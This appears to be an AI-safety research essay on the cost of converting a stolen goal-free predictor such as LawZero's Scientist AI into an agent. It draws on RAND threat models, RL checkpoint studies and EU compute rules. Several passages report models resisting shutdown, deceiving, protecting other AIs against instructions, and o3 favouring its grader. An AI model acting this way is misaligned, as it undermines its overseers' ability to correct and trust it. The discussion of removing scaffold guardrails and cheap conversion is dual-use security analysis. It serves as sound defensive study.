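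Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on published training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think. They gave each checkpoint the same 76 scenarios, and GPT-4o judged whether the responses showed behaviour such as deception or evading shutdown. The share that did was 25.0% after SFT. It rose to 38.2% after DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. It peaked at 46.1% at step 200 of RL and fell to 11.8% in the final model. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the share fell from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% after RL.

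The peak is weak evidence that early RL encouraged this behaviour. Most of the rise had already happened during DPO, and at the peak the model showed the behaviour in only six more scenarios than it did after DPO. The checkpoints on either side scored 34.2% and 38.2%, so the peak could be due to chance.

The later fall is better supported. Between SFT and the final model, the behaviour disappeared from 13 scenarios and appeared in three new ones. But a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of responses on average. The team also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, so some may have been cut off before the chosen action appeared.

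Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers in mathematics or code does little to encourage a model to gather resources or avoid shutdown. Training on long tasks where resources help could have a different effect, and so could RLHF. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a 2023 evaluation found that models with more RLHF training more often expressed a preference for avoiding shutdown. But a model's stated preferences are weaker evidence than its behavior.

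Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they value their own survival. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied Gemini 2.5 Pro in a test where earlier researchers had reported such resistance. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance stopped when the prompt clearly stated that complying with shutdown took priority.

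This supports the view that RL-trained models pursue the task in the prompt and hold no lasting goal. A model that resists shutdown to finish a job is still goal-directed, but the user supplied the goal. A single test can't rule out a weaker drive that clear instructions override. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two other studies of self-preservation and called the evidence positive but weak. Both studies put models in extreme situations, and in one the model could protect its goal only by taking a harmful action. The behaviour may therefore reflect the scenarios more than a general drive.

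### Goals learned from human text

Yoshua Bengio argues that models pick up goals before any RL. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that a model trained to imitate people also inherits their drives, including self-preservation. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified, and argue that RLHF amplifies it. On this view, RL strengthens and directs goals that an ordinary base model already has, which would help explain why a small amount of RL can have a large effect.

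Bengio's main example is peer-preservation, in which a model disobeys instructions to protect another AI from being shut down. He finds this hard to explain as a result of RL, because it's unclear how protecting another AI would help a model reach its own goals or earn reward. Protecting others like oneself is, however, typical human behavior.

University of California researchers who studied peer-preservation also suggested that models might copy patterns from human data (Fortune, 2026) or have a general aversion to harming other agents. But their study tested chatbots, which have normally been through further training, so it can't isolate what pretraining contributed. Testing base models on the same scenarios would be more informative.

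More direct evidence suggests that pretraining shapes a model's character. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits. The patterns formed early in pretraining, and adding them to the finished chat model still changed how strongly it showed those traits. Further training seems to have adjusted existing traits. But a trait isn't a goal, since a model can write in a selfish or friendly manner without trying to achieve anything.

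In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose an explanation that fits much of this. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant. A base model will portray fear when it continues a story about a robot that fears shutdown, but not when it continues a recipe. On this account, any goals belong to the character that the text calls for, and they change when the text does. Further training makes the assistant appear almost every time, along with whatever goals it has.

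If this explanation is complete, Bengio is right that base models contain human-like drives, but no single drive controls what the model does. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* leaves open whether further training also gives a model goals beyond producing plausible text. o3's tendency to side with the grader grew during RL, which makes that possibility hard to dismiss.

### Whether models pursue goals consistently

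Even a model with a goal may pursue it erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, regard language models before RL as systems that developers still have to train to act as optimisers. To measure how consistently trained models behave, they split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result lies from the target, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Suppose one archer's arrows land on average 3 cm left of the target, with a variance of 1, and another's land 1 cm left, with a variance of 9. Total error is the square of the bias plus the variance, so it is 10 for both archers, but variance accounts for 10% of the first archer's error and 90% of the second's. A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would resemble the first archer, because most of its error would come from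 bias.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on tasks including science questions and programming. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance rather than bias. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem, which were about equally successful. They also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser step by step. As the networks grew larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they improved more at finding the right target than at approaching it reliably.

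Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures on long tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That is a reasonable reading of their results, but scattered failures don't show that a model has no goal, because it could be pursuing one unreliably. Their tasks also had clear correct answers and, in their view, well-designed rewards, whereas the o3 experiment deliberately put the grader and the developer in conflict. In that experiment, the late checkpoint followed the grader quite consistently.

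### Assigned goals and a model's own goals

No published study appears to measure the smallest amount of RL needed to make a predictor pursue goals. Højmark and colleagues don't report how much RL separated o3's checkpoints, and even the earliest had already been through some. OLMo's checkpoints cover a known number of steps, but the comparison begins after SFT and tests for instrumental behaviour rather than how well the model pursues a given goal. A direct test would run RL on a base model, save frequent checkpoints, and measure how fully each one uses its abilities to pursue goals it never trained on. The small training budgets in earlier experiments show how little RL is needed to improve performance, but producing a goal may take a different amount.

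Someone who steals a model may not need it to have goals of its own. The thief already has a goal and needs a policy that uses the model's abilities on the assigned task and adapts when something goes wrong. Lasting goals could even get in the way. A model with the goal of pleasing a grader might fake its results, and one with the goal of protecting other AIs might refuse to shut them down.

A scaffold can also supply the assigned goal. Suppose a predictor estimates that three plans have a 20%, 50% and 70% chance of achieving what the user wants. The scaffold chooses the third, and if an obstacle lowers that plan's chance to 5%, it switches to the second. The whole system finds another way to pursue the same goal when blocked, although the predictor only estimates each plan's chance of success. Asking the predictor about a different goal would redirect the system without any retraining.

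A predictor with no goals of its own may therefore still be easy to turn into an agent. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument for LawZero's predictor concerns goals that might arise inside it. They exclude deliberate misuse by people, and say that their guarantees don't prevent someone from using the predictor as part of an agent.

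## A predictor designed to have no goals: LawZero's Scientist AI

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit with Bengio as its scientific director, wants to build a predictor called Scientist AI that stays free of goals even at superhuman ability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* described the idea without equations in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues formalized it mathematically in July 2026. No full-scale version exists, so any estimate of how hard it would be to turn into a goal-directed policy has to rely on the design and on experience with other models.

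### Telling "someone said X" from "X is true"

Scientist AI would take a statement and some context, and return the probability that the statement is true. It could handle "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", but not "Hello!", which is neither true nor false. A base model instead continues text as some writer might have done, so it can repeat a writer's false beliefs, such as that the Earth is flat.

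The raw training data would be much the same as a language model's, but software would label it first. Most sentences would become records that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, "Hello!" would become "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'", a statement that is true or false. Only direct measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of computer programs would be recorded as facts.

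The model would then learn to explain these records. Whenever someone in the data claims X, a component called the Explainer has to include "X is true" among the possible explanations, and the predictor has to give it a probability. If a flat-Earth society says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the claim being true would explain the record, but the claim conflicts with almost everything else in the data, so a shared false belief is a better explanation. Users could later ask about the Earth itself as well as what people say about it.

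The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, which weighs each theory by its prior probability and by how well it explains the data. The prior halves with every extra bit that it takes to write the theory down. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses this to argue that theories with hidden agendas would lose out, since ten extra bits of instructions for a hidden agent would cut a theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024. (Theories that describe ordinary people's goals pay for their length too, but they earn it back because so much of the data is about what people want and do.)

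Bengio and colleagues assume that the model would carry the distinction between verified facts and claims over from mathematics to questions about people. This is probably the most doubtful step, and they propose tests of it. The data would contain many verified facts about proofs and programs but very few about motives or politics, where the model would have little except claims. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a failure would show up as probabilities far from 0 and 1. That kind of failure would be harmless, but the model could instead treat widely repeated claims as true and be confidently wrong.

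### No reward for what the answers cause

The other main design choice is consequence-invariance, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the heart of the safety case. Training may score the model only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data. Nothing may favour one version over another because of what happens when people use its answers. This rules out RL on real-world outcomes and less obvious feedback, such as releasing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts come true most often. A forecaster selected this way could improve its record by making the world easier to predict.

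The model may still predict consequences, including those of its own answers. For example, if voters trust its election forecasts, predicting a win for either candidate might make that candidate win. The scaffold around the model then has to choose between the self-fulfilling answers using explicit rules that people can inspect.

The formal definition considers every way of reshuffling future events that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. Call such a reshuffling σ, and write Q(y | x) for the probability that the predictor gives to y in context x. The predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every σ,

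Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line, where the published forecast influences the next step. To steer the marker to +5, a predictor would have to push it right from both 3 and −3. But swapping left and right is one of the permitted reshufflings, so a push to the right at 3 requires an equal push to the left at −3. A consequence-invariant predictor therefore can't steer to +5. It could still steer to 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 in place. The definition thus excludes many hidden aims, but not all. LawZero also requires the symmetry only of the training process, since a trained model can break it through ordinary errors.

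### Why training should not produce a dangerous predictor

A perfectly trained predictor would match the Bayesian posterior, which has no goals for what happens next. Real training is imperfect, so the safety argument is about whether the remaining errors could together produce something like a hidden plan.

The argument concerns harms that a single wrong answer is unlikely to cause, such as an AI system escaping human oversight. Before the scaffold releases an answer, a check called the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of harm, and the scaffold withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A harmful plan would get past the guardrail only if the predictor underestimated the danger many times, in ways that fit together.

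Predictors with errors arranged like that should be extremely rare, even among predictors with the same overall error. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where serious harm would take 100 wrong safety judgments for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio likewise argued in an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

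Training could still find these rare predictors if something guided it towards them. Consequence-invariance removes the most obvious guide, because no training signal depends on what the answers cause. The resulting theorem is

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any given level of error before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a million, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor after training would be at most one in a million.

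The proof takes only a few lines, so the strength of the argument depends on how well small values of R and C can be justified. Nobody can compute either directly. Adversarial testing could show that R is large, but not that it is small. The chatbot example also depends heavily on the assumption that the misjudgments are independent. If a single misconception about gradual influence caused all 10,000 of them, the share of dangerous predictors would be one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues offer their figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in neural networks often share a cause, so R could be much larger than the example suggests.

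The argument also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that many answers that each pass the guardrail won't together raise the risk too far.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Bengio and colleagues' argument covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, so it excludes deliberate misuse and any agents that people build around the predictor. It also leaves out adversarial questions, training data that someone has chosen to steer the result, groups of interacting predictors, and errors from too little data or computing power.

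Almost none of the argument's conditions would hold if someone stole the weights. The guardrail is a rule in the scaffold, not part of the network. The thief would also choose the questions and could train the model further. Bengio acknowledged the general problem when he told 80,000 Hours that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could simply remove the guardrail. The theorem was not meant to show that conversion is difficult, and even a flawless proof of it would not establish how much training conversion takes.

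### Adding goals from outside

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* itself describes how a scaffold could turn the predictor into an agent, much as it can with an untuned language model. The scaffold is software that repeatedly asks the predictor what would achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and adds the result to the next question. This needs no RL. The predictor would keep no memory between questions, but the software could supply one.

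Bengio now plans to build a guarded agent on the same principle. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested querying the predictor for the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He said that the same network could serve as both policy and guardrail, because only the questions put to it differ. A guardrail needs the probability that an action will cause harm, while an agent needs the probability that it will succeed. A predictor that estimates harm well has therefore already learned much of what it needs to estimate success.

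Scientist AI might make a better starting point than an ordinary language model. In the earlier game with a prize and a frog, the model treated its own random choice of box as evidence of where the prize was. Bengio and colleagues require their predictor to treat its released answers as interventions, which can affect later events but aren't evidence about earlier ones. If Scientist AI treated an agent's actions the same way, it wouldn't make this mistake.

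The software would still have to find good actions to ask about. With 20 options at each of 50 steps, there are about 10⁶⁵ possible plans, far too many to score. Choosing one step at a time would take only 1,000 questions, but something has to propose the options. Another language model could propose them, and LawZero's design allows the scaffold to consult an untrusted agent and check its suggestions.

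Choosing the highest of many estimates also tends to select overestimates. Suppose the software compares 100 actions, of which one has a 50% chance of success and the others 30%. If the predictor's estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points, with independent errors, the software picks the best action only about a third of the time. Otherwise it picks a worse one that the predictor overrated. Bengio has a similar concern, that a capable policy will find actions that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe. He plans to have the predictor estimate how reliable its answers are, and to train the policy not to exploit the uncertain ones.

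### When a chess classifier becomes a player

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls a chess-playing AI goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and contrasts it with an ordinary classifier, which has no such preference. One critic replied that a developer could train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality. Like AlphaGo's predictor, it would become a player as soon as someone used its outputs to choose moves.

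Google DeepMind built something very close to this. It trained a model to predict the chance of winning that Stockfish, a leading chess program, would give a player, by choosing one of 128 probability bands. The company reported grandmaster-level play without search. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* describes a weakness in positions that are already won, such as king and rook against a lone king. Many moves there fall into the top band, so the model can't distinguish the ones that lead to checkmate. It may switch between winning plans without completing any of them, until the repeated positions allow a draw. The researchers avoided some of these draws by using Stockfish to finish games in which the top five moves all had a win probability above 99%.

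This example supports the critic, since a classifier played strong chess without training on the results of its own games. It also shows that an action can keep eventual success likely without making progress towards it. A scaffold around Scientist AI could have the same problem if many actions left the user's goal almost certain to be achieved, or if the predictor was so unsure that it gave them all about a 50% chance. Asking for the probability of success by a deadline might help in the first case, but no change to the question would help in the second, because the predictor lacks the knowledge to tell the actions apart.

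Defenders of the design answer that training still matters, because a powerful agent chooses its outputs for their effects and may change them if people plan to resist. A truthful predictor gives the same answer whatever people intend to do with it, and once they disconnect the scaffold, nothing is left that pursues the goal. This is a good reply to worries about accidents, which LawZero mainly aims to prevent. But the training doesn't protect against someone who steals the model and connects a scaffold on purpose. Another critic pointed out that no theorem about training can prove that nobody will add a scaffold.

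### Further training

Someone could also train the predictor to act, by rewarding the results of its actions or by giving it examples to copy. Bengio and colleagues say that training it on the downstream results of its actions would fall outside the setting they analysed and bring back the pressure towards hidden goals. Their guarantee would no longer apply, but the weights would still contain the predictor's knowledge.

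Some of this preparation may happen before any theft. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero could train the predictor on records of what agents did, what they observed and what followed. The records could come from any agent, so the predictor could learn which actions work without acting itself. Training on them would make it more useful as a guardrail, but also easier to turn into an agent.

LawZero's planned agentic version would need no conversion. According to Wiblin, Bengio believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, while critics doubt the approach would be so technically solid in practice. The July 2026 paper leaves the design of such an agent to later work. Even if the guarantees hold for LawZero's use, they wouldn't apply if someone with the weights changed the training or the scaffold.

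### Whether the results from language models carry over

The strongest reason to expect a similar result is that the predictor has to model agents to predict them. Its data would be full of people making plans, writing programs and recovering from mistakes. To explain that data well, it would need to represent what those people wanted and which actions would achieve it. Small amounts of RL worked in language models because pretraining had already supplied this kind of knowledge.

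Bengio and colleagues also argue that Scientist AI would keep the information an ordinary language model has. In principle, one could recover next-token predictions by asking it how likely each possible token is to come next. The answers would amount to a language model, and sampling from them would give a policy that imitates the writers in the data. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the simplest version would take 100,000 questions to produce one token, so the procedure is more useful as evidence of what the network would know than as a practical way to use it. The team hasn't tested the claim.

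Published training budgets for language models can't simply be applied to a predictor like Scientist AI, which returns a probability. RL needs successful attempts to reinforce, and Scientist AI makes no attempts until another component turns its answers into actions. For the same reason, pass@k has no direct equivalent for it.

Knowing about the world may also not be enough to act in it. Wiblin pointed out to Bengio that models from a year or two earlier were very knowledgeable but struggled to navigate a web page, and that fixing this took a lot of extra training. The agent experiments are reason for similar caution, since most of the successful projects began with models that could already act.

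Some critics go further and argue that a system can't learn cause and effect without acting. If so, Scientist AI would be a poor planner, and a scaffold would turn it into only a weak agent. But it could learn a good deal about causes from the records of other people's experiments in its data, and from knowing that causes come before their effects. It might learn less efficiently than a system that chose its own experiments.

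How well the evidence transfers also depends on which version someone steals. LawZero plans to train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, and to fine-tune larger existing ones. A fine-tuned version would start from the weights of an ordinary language model, so results on language models would probably apply to it fairly well. Bengio accepts that it would lack the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch. The evidence about conversion applies less well to the models trained from scratch, which have the stronger safety argument.

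The small models could provide better evidence. LawZero plans to compare them with ordinary models of the same size and training data, to see which are more honest and more capable. Researchers could also give both kinds the same scaffold, and then the same small amount of RL, to test whether the new design makes models harder to turn into goal-directed policies. There is reason to doubt that it does so when only the scaffold is added, because a scaffold mainly needs accurate probabilities of what actions will lead to, and LawZero is trying to make those as accurate as it can.

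## What a thief would have to spend

Someone who stole a predictor that cost $100 million to pretrain could probably turn it into a capable agent for a few million to a few tens of millions of dollars. That price would stop a lone hacker and most criminal groups, but not a government. The estimate is rough because it assumes thieves would spend money much as legitimate developers do.

### Costs that remain after the theft

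Stealing a model's weights saves the thief most of the cost of building it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Sella Nevo, who led the study, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a thief also avoids paying for the talent and infrastructure. A thief who runs the model privately escapes the developer's monitoring, and safety training offers little protection because further training can undo it. Nevo described the remaining needs, such as computing power to run the model and some knowledge of machine learning, as "fairly small potatoes".

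He was talking about models that already do what users ask. A thief who wants an agent but has only a predictor has to spend more.

Running the model is the most predictable expense. RAND estimated in 2024 that it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and prices have since fallen. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, or less than a tenth of a cent per thousand tokens.

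Those prices are for customers who share hardware, but a thief needs enough chips to hold the whole model. A model of about a terabyte, like Composer 2, would need about 16 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. At that rate, running 16 chips for a year would cost $210,000 to $420,000.

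The thief also needs demonstrations or practice tasks. Researchers have published plenty for mathematics and programming, including the s1 examples and the Tmax tasks. A thief with a less common purpose might have to pay experts to write demonstrations, or build a simulated environment with a reliable grader. Graders can easily go wrong, as the faulty tests in SWE-Gym show.

Skilled staff could cost as much as the training. Ten engineers earning $300,000 a year would cost $1.5 million for six months' work. Some training runs would probably also fail, as some did during the development of DeepSWE and Tmax.

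### A budget for a $100 million predictor

The earlier cases suggest three sizes for the final training run. For InstructGPT, RL took 1.6% as much compute as pretraining, and for R1-Zero it took 3.8% as many GPU-hours. For Composer 1.5, post-training took more compute than pretraining, so the third estimate assumes that the two used equal compute.

But developers also pay for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, estimated the share of a company's research and development (R&D) compute spending that goes to the final training runs of released models. Using documents that the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax published before listing their shares in January 2026, they estimated 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. Epoch had earlier estimated OpenAI's share at 9.6% in 2024.

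If the final run made up the same share of a thief's total spending, the thief would spend between 4.4 and 10.4 times the cost of that run.

| Size of the final run | Final run alone | With MiniMax's overhead | With OpenAI's overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's ratio (1.6%) | $1.6 million | $7 million | $17 million |
| R1-Zero's ratio (3.8%) | $3.8 million | $17 million | $40 million |
| Equal to pretraining (100%) | $100 million | $440 million | $1 billion |

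The first row is probably too low because InstructGPT's 1.6% is a share of arithmetic operations, and each operation costs more in RL than in pretraining. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in RL. At the midpoints of these ranges, an operation costs twice as much in RL, so the final run would cost $3.3 million, close to the R1-Zero estimate.

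The R1-Zero estimate may be too high, because the cost of RL depends on the size of the model and the number and length of its attempts, and not directly on the amount of pretraining data. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on pretraining, 19 times as much as DeepSeek spent on V3-Base, and increases model size and data by the same factor, about 4.3. Repeating R1-Zero's run on the larger model would then cost about 4.3 times DeepSeek's $203,000, or roughly $900,000. A thief might still spend more to train the larger model on harder tasks with longer attempts.

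The overhead is even less certain. Denain and Wu's shares cover whole companies, including research for later models that a thief would have no reason to do. The shares also cover all training, most of which may have been pretraining, so the overhead for RL alone could be quite different.

A thief's overhead could be lower because other people have already done much of the research. Methods such as GRPO are public, and the thief could practise on small open models before touching the stolen one. The thief may also be satisfied with a working agent, while a company has to compete with the best. Denain and Wu expected followers to need fewer experiments for similar reasons, but their evidence is mixed, since MiniMax fits the pattern and Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% as well if they leave out its video models, one of which they could price only very roughly.

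The overhead could also be higher. The thief can't ask the developer how the model works or what has already failed, and may have to keep the project secret from cloud companies and investigators. An unusual predictor like Scientist AI would make the work harder, because the published methods are for models that write text.

DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on V3's final training run, but analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026). Most of that hardware also served other projects, so the total isn't the price of one model. A thief could rent chips instead of buying them, but would still need people with experience like that of DeepSeek's staff.

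### Which thieves could afford it

RAND sorts attackers into five categories by the people, time and money behind one operation. The last column of this table compares each budget with the final runs in the previous table.

| Category | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget | Final runs it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for days | $1,000 | None |
| 2 | Professional hackers | One person for weeks | $10,000 | None |
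| 3 | Crime groups and insiders | Ten people for months | $1 million | None |
| 4 | State-backed groups | 100 people for a year | $10 million | InstructGPT's or R1-Zero's ratio |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by leading states | 1,000 people for years | $1 billion | All three |

These budgets are for the theft, so the comparison shows only the scale of each attacker's resources. A government that spends $10 million to steal a model can spend more on using it. An insider may be able to steal the weights for almost no money but be unable to pay for the training.

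RAND also defines five security levels, each of which should stop attackers in the category with the same number. Level 2 is mostly good standard practice and isn't designed to stop insiders. Level 3 adds strict limits on who can access the weights and how much anyone can copy. Level 5 is so demanding that RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop the most capable states. In a later essay for IFP, a US think tank, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach Level 5.

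The cost of turning a stolen predictor into an agent matters most when the developer has weak security. At level 1 or 2, insiders and criminal groups can steal the model as well as governments can, and many of them couldn't afford the conversion. Once a developer reaches level 3, the thieves who still succeed are mostly governments, which can afford it.

Even trusted staff pose a considerable insider risk. Nevo imagines a company that gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98% confident in each of them. The chance that none would steal the weights is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%.

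An insider who can't pay for training could sell the weights to someone who can, or publish them. People with access leaked Meta's first Llama model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, although neither company had guarded its model closely. Once weights are public, only one group has to pay for the training, and everyone else can copy the result.

The thief's costs also depend on the model's size. Ivison and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter Tmax agent for an estimated $6,000 to $9,000, which a professional hacker could afford. LawZero plans to train its first models from scratch at about that size or smaller. The Tmax agent started from a model that could already act, so a pure predictor would probably cost more to convert, but the cost of converting a small one would do little to deter a thief.

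The 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keeps the five categories and their budgets but extends the framework from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. According to the report, stolen weights give an adversary a capability it can use without further research. This is less true of a predictor if the thief wants an agent, because turning it into one may take the kind of know-how that the report covers.

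This matters for a developer like LawZero, which plans to build its own agent around its predictor, because a thief who got both the weights and a working agent design would avoid much of the research overhead. The report notes that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Agent designs are also hard to protect, since an employee can give away an important idea in a conversation.

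Restricting access to chips is unlikely to stop a government. At $2 per GPU-hour, the $3.8 million estimated for R1-Zero buys 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about 2,000 chips for 40 days. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in September 2026 that trade data are consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

### Why steal a predictor at all?

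A thief who only wants an agent can download one for free. Companies such as Z.ai and DeepSeek publish the weights of models that already write code, use tools and work through long tasks, so the thief would not need to turn a predictor into an agent.

The best open-weight models are also not far behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model in its cyber index, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

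In AISI's July tests, the previous version, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on 70 short cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against a well-protected company. Safeguards did little to hold back the open models AISI tested.

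Open models were cheaper to run, too. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. A lag of several months can mean a large difference in ability when the best models improve quickly. In April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest jumps it had ever recorded, and it warned that its results don't predict whether open models will match them as fast.

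A stolen predictor is therefore valuable mainly for knowledge that open models lack. For example, it might be better at predicting which experiments will work, or it might have been trained on confidential data.

Open models also make conversion cheaper. A scaffold could use an open-weight agent to propose actions and the stolen predictor to choose among them, without further training. The thief would then pay for software and for running two models, which could cost far less than the training runs in the budget. It is uncertain how well this would work, because the predictor could choose only from the actions that the weaker agent proposes.

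Delay also reduces the value of the theft. Suppose a stolen predictor knows as much as the best closed models, and open models lag them by six and a half months. If turning the predictor into an agent takes three months, that agent will know more than open models for only about three and a half months. R1-Zero's final run took just over eight days, so most of such a delay would come from preparation and failed attempts.

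Nevo is less reassured by how quickly better models overtake a leading one. He argues that a model that can help someone do something terrible remains dangerous after better models appear. That is true, but once an equally dangerous model is free to download, protecting the first one from theft no longer prevents much harm.

### Compute thresholds for modified models

Because conversion takes little compute, it can also fall outside rules that use compute to decide when a modified model needs new oversight. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has legal duties, such as documenting how it works. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

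None of the low-compute conversions would come close to the threshold. InstructGPT's RL used about a twentieth of it, and R1-Zero's probably used less than a hundredth, measured in arithmetic operations. A scaffold uses no training compute. Composer 2 would exceed the threshold by a factor of about nine, but Cursor started from a model that was already a coding agent. By this measure, improving an existing agent can count as a significant change even though turning a predictor into one doesn't.

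A company that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it has to use a fixed threshold instead. The law firm Freshfields gives this as a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable and potentially dangerous ones, and a third of 10²³ for others. The first threshold is more than 500 times R1-Zero's estimated 6 × 10²¹ operations, and the second is between five and six times that estimate.

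The rule may be more flexible than a fixed compute threshold. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission assesses case by case whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and using more than a third of the compute only creates a presumption that it does. Regulators could then treat a conversion that uses little compute as significant. But the Commission's own FAQ describes the threshold more strictly, and companies will probably rely on the FAQ.

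A high threshold makes sense because thousands of companies fine-tune models for harmless purposes, and covering them all would create a lot of paperwork for little safety. Compute is also easy to measure before anyone has tested the finished model. A better rule for this case might keep the compute threshold but add a second trigger for modifications that let a model carry out long tasks by itself. Regulators would need agreed tests for that, and AISI's costs of a few dollars per task suggest they would be inexpensive to run.

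Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that experts and EU governments have also urged the Commission to update the 2023 compute limit for original models, which dozens of models may soon exceed. That limit may cover too many models, while the one-third rule would miss conversions that use little compute.

Such a rule would not stop a thief, who is unlikely to report the modification. It matters for companies that legally obtain a predictor and turn it into an agent. Even with these companies, the AI Office, which enforces these parts of the AI Act, has so far relied mainly on technical discussions, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

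### How much protection a lack of agency adds

Bengio has not said that his predictor would be impossible to convert into an agent. After his April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), an audience member asked whether someone could fine-tune or prompt a non-agentic AI into becoming an agent. He answered mostly by describing how his team might build safe agents from it. He told another questioner that the predictor wouldn't become an agent naturally, because "we decide to turn this non-agentic thing into an agent", but after a theft the thief would make that decision. In the talk, Bengio had warned that very intelligent machines could be dangerous in the wrong hands even if people never lost control of them.

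A model's lack of agency still has some security value. It could stop an insider or a criminal group with a few hundred thousand dollars from getting a first-rate agent. A conversion costing $17–40 million would exceed the $10 million that RAND assumes for a theft by an ordinary state-backed operation, so the government would have to give the operation a higher priority. A project with more staff and thousands of chips also gives investigators more chances to notice it.

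The delay helps defenders too. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. If a developer discovers a theft quickly, defenders could use the weeks or months that conversion takes in the same way. The delay protects only against uses that require an agent, because a predictor that answers questions about weaknesses or weapons could do harm in the meantime.

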